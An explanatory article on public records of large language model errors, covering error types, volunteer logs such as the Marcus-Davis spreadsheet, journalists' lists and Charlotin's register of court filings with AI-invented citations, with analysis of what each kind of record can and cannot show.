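# Catalogues of Factual and Reasoning Errors in Large Language Models

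## What counts as an error, and what kinds of record exist

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text in reply to text. Their answers are fluent and often useful, but sometimes false. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, researchers, lawyers, journalists and volunteers have kept public lists of false answers, from spreadsheets of screenshots to databases of court rulings. The value of such a list as evidence of a model's reliability depends on what its compilers counted as an error and whether they also recorded correct answers.

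### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

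The probabilities come from training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers collect and clean an immense body of examples from across the internet and run a neural network over it for weeks or months. The network consists of connected units, and the training software adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to reduce the network's mistakes. At this stage, a mistake means giving a low probability to the token that came next in the training text. If that probability is p, the penalty is −log p, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. Training lowers the average penalty, which is calculated without checking whether the text is true.

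This first stage, pretraining, yields a base model, which continues text in the manner of its training data. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. People rate sample answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they preferred more probable. For mathematics and code, automatic checks can replace human ratings. Many recent models also learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Last, the developer builds the model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. When a product searches the web, it adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input, and the model continues from that text as it would from any other. The same model can therefore fail a question with search off and pass it with search on, so an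 entry in a list of errors is hard to check later if it omits such details.

Because the software picks tokens at random, a model can give different answers to the same question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of them wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

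An operator can remove the random pick by setting a control called temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token, but answers may still vary. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He ran the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3, a large open model, and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 runs gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because a server handles many users' requests in batches, the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers, and sums of rounded numbers depend on that order. When He made the order independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts matched.

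Both birthplaces are correct, so variation is not in itself an error. But it means that any single recorded answer, right or wrong, is one of several the model could have given.

### Factual errors, fabrications and reasoning errors

A factual error is a false statement about the world, whatever its cause. A fabrication is a factual error that invents something that does not exist, such as a court case, a paper or a quotation. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. None of the chatbots searched the web. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2002), DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005), and Meta's Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007). The actual title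 is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). All three titles the chatbots gave are fabrications, but they are plausible because a computer scientist in Kalai's field might have worked on any of those topics. The wrong years are ordinary factual errors. ChatGPT's answer is harder to catch because it names the right university.

A reasoning error is a conclusion that does not follow from the information given, or a faulty step on the way to one. The same researchers give the example of asking how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7. The question requires no outside information, so a web search may not help, whereas it might well have found the dissertation. Part of the difficulty is that the model receives the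 word in chunks called tokens, for example D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a chain of thought, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

Some reasoning errors include an argument for the wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle about something "dark as night" that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The answer is a coffee bean. A system without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube". It acknowledged that sugar cubes are white, but argued that a sugar cube still fits "dark as night" because it looks dark once it is in the coffee.

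Researchers define these errors differently. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) defines a reasoning failure as a response that departs significantly from logical coherence, relevance to the context or factual correctness. By that definition, a wrong birthday could qualify even though it involves no reasoning. The word "hallucination", the most common label in this literature, is even looser. Kalai and colleagues use it to mean a plausible falsehood. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, applies it to output that conflicts with the user's input or the model's training data, and treats truth about the world as a separate matter.

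Two of their examples show why it helps to ask what an answer contradicts. In one, the user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. The model answers Paris, which is where they were actually held, but the answer is wrong because it contradicts the document. A reader can find this error by checking the document alone. In the other, the user asks about a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, which does not exist, and the model describes its "unique collections". Nothing in the question shows that the shop is invented, so a checker has to consult other sources. Many surveys call errors of the first kind "intrinsic" and errors of the second kind "extrinsic", though the schemes for classifying errors otherwise differ a good deal.

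Sources differ on how to classify outdated facts. A model whose training data end in September 2023 may name the Tokyo games, held in 2021, as the most recent Summer Olympics. That answer was false when Bang and colleagues wrote, since Paris had hosted the games in 2024, but they decline to call it a hallucination because it agreed with everything in the training data. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025), announcing the results of a large test of chatbots on news questions, counted outdated information among the accuracy problems. One of its examples, as The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reported, was ChatGPT naming Francis as the current Pope after his death. The EBU's choice is sensible for someone who wants to know who the Pope is, because the answer is false whatever caused it. The distinction is more useful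 to a developer deciding what to repair, because fresh information would fix this error but might do nothing for an invented bookstore. Under either classification, the entry needs a date so that readers can later tell whether the answer was wrong when the model gave it.

The other hard case is a true conclusion that rests on a bad step. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. By the definition above, the first calculation contains a reasoning error and no factual error, and a grader who looks only at the final answer will mark it right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) complain in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that standard tests often reward AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as search) when they "luck into" a right answer through bad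 reasoning. People who collect failures are likely to miss these cases too, since a correct answer gives them no reason to check the steps.

### Confident wording and internal certainty

A confident error is one stated without any sign of doubt. Yona and colleagues would use the word "hallucination" only for these errors. They consider a suitably hedged wrong answer a hypothesis that the user can check.

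Yona and colleagues distinguish linguistic uncertainty, the doubt that the words express, from intrinsic uncertainty, which is high when the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. In Kalai's birthday example, the model gave three different dates without hedging, so its wording expressed no doubt even though it had no settled answer. The required format left no room for a hedge, but the instruction did allow the model to withhold a date. According to Yona and colleagues, current models mostly word their answers decisively even when their internal confidence is low. A model can also return the same false answer every time, in which case firm wording matches its internal state. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes". Better hedging would not expose them, because the model has no internal doubt to report.

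A model's internal probabilities are informative in aggregate. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards. However, calibration does not guarantee that the probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer a probability of 60% and was right 60% of the time.

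A reader also cannot take a hedge at face value. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) compares the hedging phrases in models' answers with an estimate of internal confidence based on how consistent the answers are. Models of various sizes used the same phrase for substantially different levels of confidence across sets of questions, often in line with how hard the questions were. "Probably" may thus express a different degree of certainty in an answer about chemistry than in one about football.

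A screenshot of an error preserves little more than the wording. It can show that the error was confident under the definition, but estimating how certain the model was requires running the same question many times on the same model or having access to the model's probabilities.

### Four kinds of record

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of answers they were drawn from. People who compile errors nearly always know how many they have, but whether they know the total number of answers depends on the kind of record they keep.

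An error log is a public list of individual failures, which people submit or select because they are failures. *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things*, a January 2023 post by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, announced one and invited the public to add to it. They acknowledged that one could argue for including positive examples, but left them out because another site already collected ChatGPT output of every kind. They also warned that rerunning the post's prompts might produce the same error, a different error or the correct answer. An error log can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it doesn't record how many people tried a similar question and got a good answer.

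A register lists errors that surfaced in real use and that a court, a journal or the press recorded. *AI Hallucination Cases*, kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, is a large register of court decisions. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI and, at Charlotin's discretion, some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. A judge's finding is much firmer evidence than a stranger's screenshot, but this kind of record also leaves out right answers. A brief whose AI-drafted citations are all genuine leads to no such ruling, and neither does a fake citation that nobody notices. Charlotin states that the database does not track all fake citations or all AI use in court filings.

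In an audit, researchers put a planned set of questions to a product in public use and grade every answer. In one such audit, the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded 2,709 answers as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each of several criteria. Because the data include answers without faults, the auditors could report that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. That figure includes faults other than factual errors, such as missing sources, and 20% of answers had significant problems of accuracy.

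A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers put to many models. Song and colleagues write that someone often finds a glaring failure with a simple test, and others then build a larger evaluation to learn how general it is. A benchmark records right answers as well as wrong ones. Its scores can also be compared across models, unlike entries in a log, because every model gets the same questions.

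The usual score, the percentage of correct answers, does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions such as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used question sets and found that nine gave no credit for abstentions. Suppose two models each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly, but the first answers the other 40 wrongly while the second replies "I don't know" to them. Both score 60%, although the first has made 40 errors and the second none.

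## Public logs of chatbot errors kept by researchers and volunteers

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, and Ernest Davis of New York University had published lists of language model failures for years before they opened their public log in January 2023. They chose the tests for the earlier lists themselves and openly explained how, but they let contributors choose most of the examples in the 2023 log.

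### Two lists from before ChatGPT

In August 2020, Marcus and Davis tested the common sense of GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI refused them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests for them. Most of the prompts were openings of short everyday stories, which GPT-3 had to continue. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 results. Marcus and Davis judged 71 continuations successes, 70 failures and 16 "flawed", meaning nearly right or only barely possible.

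Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt through GPT-3 twice, once at temperature zero and once at 0.7, and often got different results. In one story, you absent-mindedly pour a teaspoon of bleach into your cranberry juice, can't smell it because you have a cold, and drink it. At temperature zero, GPT-3 continued, "You are in the hospital now." In its continuation at 0.7, the juice tasted OK and nothing else happened. At temperature zero, GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" when the added ingredient was grape juice, which is harmless.

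Marcus and Davis counted 70 failures in 157 tests, or 45%, but called their counts "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be hard for this kind of program. They had also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that the game handled well, without keeping a record of those. Their list includes the total number of tests, which a log of failures alone lacks, but because of how they chose the prompts, the 45% is not a general error rate.

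Marcus and Davis's list gives the settings of every run and often the reason for the verdict, so readers can disagree with it. In one story, a restaurant serves you soup without a spoon, and GPT-3 has you ask your neighbor to share his. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, but a more lenient judge might have called it flawed.

In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), Davis described the results of further tests he ran on GPT-3 that year as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". For example, he left out about ten right answers to questions on a story about two characters called Chloe and Alexander. When the public log opened in January 2023, two of his first entries were mistakes by ChatGPT on what appears to be the same story. Someone who reads only the log would not learn that an older model had given about ten right answers to similar questions.

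### How Marcus and Davis set up the log

More than a million people tried ChatGPT within days of its release, and many posted its mistakes on Twitter or emailed them to Marcus and Davis. In the post that launched the log, Marcus and Davis wrote that these tests were more varied than any they could have devised, and in many ways better than published benchmarks. But the reports were scattered across social media, and outsiders couldn't see whatever OpenAI was collecting for its own use.

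They gave three reasons for wanting a large public collection. One was that outputs vary at random. They knew of right answers, wrong answers and refusals in reply to the same question, about the gender of the first female US president. (Their post left out the word "female", which makes it a different question. A reader pointed out the slip, but it also appears in the copy that Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, republished.)

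Another reason was that a right answer may depend on something irrelevant in the training data. Marcus and Davis cited a finding by Razeghi and colleagues that language models do arithmetic more accurately with numbers that are common in their training text, such as 24, than with less common ones, such as 23. OpenAI had not released ChatGPT's training data, so outsiders could not tell how much a given right answer depended on a near copy in that data. Marcus and Davis argued that no single example would suffice and that the best anyone could do was to document general tendencies.

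They also argued that no single scientist thinks of every test. They had been probing language models for three years and had thought specifically about simple arithmetic, but it had never occurred to them to check whether a model could count.

This last argument is the best case for a public log, because a crowd can add variety. But random variation and hidden training data weaken a logged failure as evidence as much as they weaken a success. If the output varies, the logged answer may be the one bad answer in ten. If rare numbers make arithmetic harder, a failure with a rare number may be as untypical as a success with a common one. To find a general tendency, contributors would have had to rerun their prompts and report how often each one failed, but the log had no field for failure rates.

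Marcus and Davis enlisted five colleagues (Jim Hendler, William Hsu, Evelina Leivada, Vered Shwartz and Michael Witbrock), and Michael Ma gave technical help. Contributors had to name the model, briefly describe the error, supply either a screenshot or the text, and give an email address, which the organizers wanted for verification and did not publish. They could also add the type of error, a link and further comments. Anyone could browse the entries at any time. The log had no separate fields for the test date, model version or correct answer.

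The organizers moderated lightly, preferring to include too much rather than too little, and conceded that they did not find every example fully compelling. They called their list of error types "rough, arbitrary, and incomplete". They saw the collection as a counterweight to press coverage that dwelt on ChatGPT's successes, and named a *New York Times* article by Kevin Roose as an example. This motive doesn't make any entry false, but it is a reason to expect them to have looked harder for errors than for evidence against them.

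They did invite readers to test how replicable the errors were. One reader commented under the post that ChatGPT had answered every example in it correctly. That comment is also anecdotal, and provides about as much evidence as a single logged failure.

### The first 97 entries

The log's first 97 entries, excluding a row that Marcus made to test the form, run from January 5 to January 10, 2023. Later contributors may have submitted a different mix of errors.

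Davis made 40 of the 97 entries. At least 27 of his were errors that other people had found, which he copied from Twitter, Facebook or LinkedIn or got from acquaintances; seven came from Andrew Sundstrom. Jim Salsman made eight entries, Bill Benzon five and Rolf Schwitter four. Most of the other contributors made one or two, and five entries don't have a contributor's name. The model column lists ChatGPT for 89 entries.

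Contributors could choose several types for one entry or make up their own, and some did, among them "Feeble humor" and "Botched document summary". These were the most common labels, with separate counts for the first and last days:

| Label | All 97 entries | January 5 (19 entries) | January 10 (27 entries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 29 | 2 | 11 |
| Misinformation / factual error | 24 | 0 | 13 |
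| Math | 22 | 6 | 6 |
| Physical reasoning | 17 | 6 | 2 |
| Temporal reasoning | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Bias | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Nobody logged a factual error on January 5, but by January 10 almost half the entries had that label. The simpler explanation is a change of contributors, though OpenAI may have adjusted ChatGPT in the meantime. Davis made 18 of the 19 entries on the first day and only 2 of the 27 on the last. He tested whether ChatGPT could count, follow a story or work out which way a nail points when someone hammers it into a wall. Later contributors asked about poems, history, African languages and themselves. The totals therefore reflect both ChatGPT's weaknesses and what the contributors chose to ask.

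Several entries record fabrications. John Warner got seven references from an OpenAI model listed in the log as Davinci-3, and none of them exists. Davis, who copied the example from Twitter, remarked that they had "curiously similar titles". Cristian Georgescu got ChatGPT to name four female presidents of the United States, which had never had one. Mark Achbar, a Canadian film producer, asked ChatGPT about himself. It said he was 35 and from Toronto, but he was 67 and from Ottawa. It also wrongly credited him as co-author of a book. A stranger would have had to look up these facts to catch the errors.

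Others are reasoning errors that anyone can check from the answer alone. Hannah Bast asked ChatGPT for people who were born and died on the same day of the year. It named five, including James Garfield (born November 19, died September 19) and John F. Kennedy (born May 29, died November 22). All ten dates are correct, but none of the five people was born and died on the same day of the year.

Alley Stoughton asked ChatGPT whether any two prime numbers differ by exactly 3. The only such pair is 2 and 5, because one of any two numbers that differ by 3 is even, and 2 is the only even prime. ChatGPT gave that pair but also listed 3 and 6, 5 and 8, 11 and 14, and 17 and 20. It then wrote a false proof that there are infinitely many such pairs.

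One entry records Sundstrom's finding that ChatGPT could continue a sequence of primes correctly but wrongly described them as Fibonacci numbers, a series in which each number is the sum of the two before it.

Some contributors asked questions with false premises. Max Little asked why genes code for different types of stars and why some positive real numbers are too large to have a natural logarithm (every positive real number has one), and ChatGPT supplied explanations. Thera Crane asked whether to worry that New Year's Day 2023 fell on a Friday the 13th. ChatGPT replied that there was no reason to worry, and when she asked for the date, it gave Friday, January 13. These are errors, because a good answer would have rejected the premise, but they are poor evidence of how often ChatGPT would have made such claims unprompted. The log mixes them with errors in reply to ordinary questions.

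### Faults in the record

Leivada, one of the organizers, logged an old puzzle in which a chocolate bar and a candy cost €1.10 together and the bar costs €1 more than the candy. The model answered that the candy costs 10 cents, and rejected the right answer, 5 cents, when she suggested it. The screenshot, link, comment and time stamp in her entry are wrong and match those in an entry that Davis had made about an invented theory of "backward epigenetic inheritance". Leivada had pasted in the whole conversation as text, so the error is still documented, but anyone who opened only the screenshot would see a different one.

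Other slips make the entries hard to count or to sort by model. The 97 entries contain fewer than 97 separate errors because some appear twice. Schwitter entered one logic problem a second time to add a missing screenshot, and both entries list the model as GPT-3 although his description says he used ChatGPT. Benzon entered a puzzle called the Towers of Warsaw twice. Little's question about genes and stars is also duplicated, because Davis copied it from Twitter and Little then submitted it himself. An unsigned entry has Achbar's name where the description of the error should be.

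Not all of the entries are errors by a language model. One contributor submitted a picture from Midjourney, an image generator, in which a polar bear teaches a class of only white boys. Another complained that ChatGPT wrote "lame & generic advertising slogans", which is a matter of taste. Davis logged a biased answer from early December 2022 and noted in the same row that ChatGPT no longer gave it.

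The most instructive gap is in three entries by Salsman, who gave ChatGPT five riddles about liars and truth-tellers from BuzzFeed. It solved two and failed three. He logged each failure as a separate entry and, without being asked, mentioned the two successes in his comments. Anyone who counts only the entries will therefore miss the successes.

The form was also poorly suited to long conversations. Ken McNamara asked about the USS *Indianapolis*, the ship that delivered parts of the first atomic bomb. ChatGPT at first described the delivery but later gave an answer in which the parts had gone down with the ship. It conceded the mistake when McNamara pressed the point, then gave the same wrong answer when he repeated his question. His screenshot shows only the concession, and the rest of the exchange is known only from his summary. Benzon, who reported errors that tended to appear after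 many exchanges, mostly linked to documents elsewhere.

### Borji's archive and the volunteer repositories

Within weeks, other people were compiling their own lists. Ali Borji posted *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (2023) on February 6 and had revised it to an eighth version by April 3. He collected examples mainly from Twitter, a GitHub repository and his own prompts, and sorted them into categories. He retested a few on the January 30, 2023 version of ChatGPT but did not describe checking the rest systematically.

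The archive is tidier than the Marcus-Davis log because one person chose and arranged the examples, and a paper is easier to cite than a row in a spreadsheet. But both contain the same kind of evidence. Davis copied many of his entries from Twitter, where Borji was also looking, so an error that appears in both collections may come from a single tweet, in which case one listing does not independently confirm the other.

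On January 2, 2023, three days before the first entries in the Marcus-Davis log, a volunteer with the user name giuven95 started "chatgpt-failures", a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share files. SourcePulse's summary of the project, *chatgpt-failures*, describes entries sorted by type of failure, each typically with a transcript, the correct answer and a link to the original post. The repository also covers Microsoft's Bing chatbot, including the emotional replies of its "Sydney" persona.

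Recording the correct answer makes an error log more useful. One entry in the Marcus-Davis log describes a stack of three boxes in which C is immediately below A, and B is higher than C. ChatGPT answered that A was on top. The entry does not give the solution, so readers have to work out for themselves that the order from the bottom is C, A, B and that B is on top. This takes a few seconds for a puzzle about boxes but could take hours for a disputed point of history.

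The repository was last changed on April 7, 2023, four days after Borji's final revision, according to Ecosyste.ms' index page for the project, *Failure archive for ChatGPT and similar models*. Both collections therefore cover ChatGPT only as it was up to early April 2023.

New logs kept appearing. Fox, in *AI in Business & Entrepreneurship*, says the Marcus-Davis log inspired a form that gathers "errors and quirks" from people who use AI at work. Van Gilst (2025), in *When AI Fails*, announced another GitHub repository, this one for failures that are funny, interesting or "outright stupid". A collector with that aim will pass over dull errors, such as a date off by one year, even though users are less likely to notice them.

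Members of Physics Forums, a discussion site, took a more balanced approach in a thread called *ChatGPT Examples, Good and Bad*, which had more than 330 posts by late October 2025. The thread is open to successes as well as failures, but members post whatever they find striking, so the proportion of good to bad examples is a poor measure of how ChatGPT performs in ordinary use. In one of the later posts, a member quotes a complaint that ChatGPT's Atlas browser answered a search for Taylor Swift without linking to her website, which may be a fault in the product but is not a false statement.

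Davis, meanwhile, continued to publish tests under his own name. *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists 14 reports, from a 2016 collection of Google Translate's mistakes to two reports from July 2025. In one of the July reports, he gave 20 mathematics problems of his own to three recent versions of ChatGPT. A single lucky answer changes the score on such a small set by five percentage points, but the reader at least knows how many problems there were.

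### Journalists' lists

Journalists were keeping lists of published errors long before chatbots. Craig Silverman started *Regret the Error*, a blog about mistakes in the news media, in 2004 and later wrote a column on the most notable ones. A colleague took over the column from 2015 to 2018 and later compiled a similar list of AI failures for 2025 at Indicator, a publication about digital deception that Silverman co-founded.

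Unlike most of the volunteers, the compiler stated what the list would exclude. It omits deliberate misuse, such as scams and disinformation, as well as self-harm and sexual images, which the compiler considered questions of safety more than of accuracy. Most entries credit the news outlet that reported the failure, so readers can trace it to a named reporter instead of an anonymous screenshot. Two sets of editors also selected each failure, first as news and then as one of the year's notable failures.

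That selection favors errors with a prominent victim or a large audience. One entry is a Super Bowl advertisement for Google's Gemini that included the claim that Gouda makes up "50 to 60 percent" of the world's cheese consumption. No reporter would have heard of this error if it had appeared only in one user's private chat. Another entry concerns a Norwegian man who sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a false claim that he had murdered his two children. A third covers Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which treated invented idioms such as "never wash a rabbit in a cabbage" as real.

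Many of the other entries are not chatbot errors. In one, the television host Chris Cuomo mistook a fake video of a congresswoman for a real one.

The Marcus-Davis log and the GitHub repository date from early 2023, but one journalistic list was still growing in late 2026. Nicole Mousicos's *AI Gone Wrong*, on the technology site Tech.co, tracks failures that have made the news and has an update dated November 6, 2026. It may have outlasted the volunteers' lists because a news site has a commercial reason to keep such a page current, which volunteers lack.

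Its scope is wider still. Four or five of the first ten entries in the November version are about false statements in text, including invented references in reports by the consulting firm PwC and a wrong diagnosis in an AI summary of a patient's scan. The others include pictures on the delivery service Just Eat of bacon and eggs floating in a glass of cola, and Ford's decision to rehire engineers to fix mistakes made by its AI systems. An entry further down covers a Wimbledon match in which a staff member accidentally switched off the electronic line judge.

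The entries differ in kind and in how many errors they cover. The one about the patient's scan covers a single error. Another summarizes a test by the financial technology firm Saturn, which put 121 questions about money to 18 AI models and found 57% of the advice inaccurate. If every model answered every question, that entry covers 2,178 answers and more than a thousand errors. A yearly count of the entries on such a page would therefore mainly reflect how much AI news its editors had picked up and would reveal little about the models.

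Both journalistic lists include a man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. According to Mousicos, he took it for three months, developed bromism, a rare form of poisoning, and was hospitalized with psychosis. The harm is well documented, but the error is less so because the answer ChatGPT gave him has not been published. The investigators could not access his chat history, so they asked ChatGPT themselves about giving up sodium chloride, and it recommended sodium bromide without a specific health warning. Their result makes the man's account more believable, but he may have received a different answer.

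## Registers of AI errors in court filings, research papers and incident reports

A brief filed in court stays on the record, and the opposing party has good reason to check it. If the brief cites a case that doesn't exist, the judge may say so in a written decision. Journals and conferences publish their papers' reference lists, so anyone can look up the cited works.

### Charlotin's register of court decisions

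Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started *AI Hallucination Cases* in April 2025. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, an ABA Journal profile (Robert, 2026), he was discussing the limits of language models in law when he realized how little data there was on the material they invent. He wanted to know whether it was a problem and, if so, how big. He had previously built a database of nearly 200,000 citations as a doctoral student at Cambridge, for a thesis on international disputes.

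He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags decisions. His coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to get, though he also lists cases from dozens of other countries. Differences between countries in the register therefore partly reflect how easy it is to get their court records.

Charlotin includes a decision only if it discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark. The court need only imply that a party relied on invented material, so some of the evidence is weak. Charlotin marks both of the following cases as "Implied". In May 2023, an appeal court in Western Australia wrote that a Mr Nash had cited fictitious authorities and may have had help, "perhaps" from a program such as ChatGPT. In October 2025, a bankruptcy court in Georgia could not find a case that the debtor had cited and said it might be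 an AI "hallucination".

Charlotin sorts the errors into types and usually gives a number for each. A "fabricated" case or document does not exist, "false quotes" do not appear in the source, and a "misrepresented" source is real but does not support what the filing says about it. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, mentions another type, reliance on cases that later courts have overturned. A search of a legal database will usually expose a fabricated case, but somebody has to read a misrepresented case to catch the error.

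*Mata v. Avianca* was the first such case to become widely known. Lawyers at Levidow, Levidow & Oberman were opposing the airline Avianca's attempt to have a personal injury claim dismissed, and they used ChatGPT for research because their database subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Charlotin's entry records ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. His summary mentions "at least six" nonexistent decisions and names six, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. He doesn't explain the difference, but the higher number may include fake cases cited inside other fake cases. When the court and the opposing lawyers challenged the cases, the firm's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written and which contained more invented citations.

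On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, and he punished them for persisting as well as for the original error. The size of a fine in the register is therefore a poor measure of how badly the model erred.

*Mata* counts as one case, although its row lists 18 errors. Other early rows fit the register's own rules only loosely. In April 2023, Brazil's electoral court fined an attorney who had filed a fable co-written with ChatGPT. Charlotin codes the fable as a fabricated exhibit or submission, but his summary doesn't describe any false statement by ChatGPT. The entry for a May 2023 case from Manchester is based on a report in the Law Society Gazette, and Charlotin notes that it is unclear whether any court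 issued a formal decision.

Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, gave the register something close to an independent check. On October 9, 2025, she downloaded it and selected 117 US cases listed as involving lawyers or paralegals. She read the court orders and found that two of the cases involved people representing themselves and one was a duplicate. Three clerical errors in 117 cases is a low rate for a list that one person maintains, and far lower than the Marcus-Davis log's.

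In the remaining 114 cases, Pfefferkorn counted 129 firms and government offices, of which 90% were solo practices or firms with 25 lawyers or fewer. The court orders named the AI tool in only 34 cases, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT. Neither figure measures risk. Small practices dominate the American legal profession, as Pfefferkorn points out, so they would head the list even if every lawyer were equally careless. To learn whether ChatGPT invents more cases than its competitors, one would need to know how many briefs lawyers drafted with each tool, and which tools were used in the other 80 cases. Even the *Mata* row lists only "ChatGPT", without a version. The register is good evidence that people file invented citations, but it can't be used to rank models.

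### Counts of court cases and the fall in 2026

The register listed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. The software vendor Vaquill reported that it had 2,184 by October 10, and Robert gave the total as 2,334 on November 23.

Other compilers get different numbers for the same courts. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared Charlotin's 1,058 US cases with those that the two main legal research services had marked with a warning. Lexis had 889 and Westlaw 797, although all three were looking for much the same thing. The gap was widest for state courts, where Charlotin had about 340 cases and Westlaw 152.

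Charlotin's counts for 2026 fell from one quarter to the next. The figures below are daily averages because only 54 days of the fourth quarter had passed when Robert's article appeared.

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| First | 462 | 5.1 |
| Second | 435 | 4.8 |
| Third | 376 | 4.1 |
| Fourth, to November 23 | 117 | 2.2 |

Part of this fall is due to cases being entered late. Between October 10 and November 23, the register grew by 150 cases, but only 117 cases belonged to the fourth quarter. If the quarters go by decision date, at least 33 of the new entries were decisions from before October.

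The spring figures suggest a longer delay. The four quarters add up to 1,390 cases, which leaves 944 from earlier years. If decisions in the second quarter were spread evenly, the November register contained about 1,630 cases that courts had decided by May 17. On May 17 the register listed 1,455, so about 175 were still missing. If another 175 were missing on November 23, all of them from July or later, the average since July would be about 4.6 cases a day, close to the second quarter's 4.8 but still below the first quarter's 5.1. On these assumptions, there was a small real decline, but most of the steep drop at the end comes from the delay in listing cases.

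Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. Use of AI has grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If more people use AI and the number of cases holds steady or falls, there are fewer cases per user, which could result from either better models or more careful lawyers.

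There is no good data on how carefully lawyers check citations. Bryan Garner, who writes about legal language for the ABA Journal, notes that no bar survey tracks this and that firms have little reason to publicize a change of habits. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) notes earlier predictions that newer models would invent less and that sanctions would deter careless filers, but it reports more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, a number that was growing each year. The paper appeared in May 2026, so it doesn't cover the rest of that year.

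The count could also fall because errors have become harder to see. Hicks describes tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The cases cited in such briefs exist, so a check for fabricated citations won't reveal these errors. Judges who don't notice them won't write about them, and the register's count could fall when only the kind of error has changed. Charlotin's categories would allow a partial test of this. If subtler errors are replacing crude ones, the ratio of misrepresented to fabricated cases should rise.

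Late entry is the only one of these explanations that the published counts support directly. They can't separate the other three.

### Charlotin and Lee on the size of the problem

Charlotin has concluded that invented material isn't a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. His judgment is more credible because he develops PelAIkan, an automated reference checker, and so has a commercial reason to say the opposite.

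Matthew Lee, a London barrister who keeps a similar list for the United Kingdom, disagrees. When he wrote about his first case in February 2025, he knew of two or three in the country and expected the problem to fade soon as the technology improved. His list reached 100 entries in October 2026, and in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) he wrote that he had been "proved wrong" and that such cases were still a significant issue.

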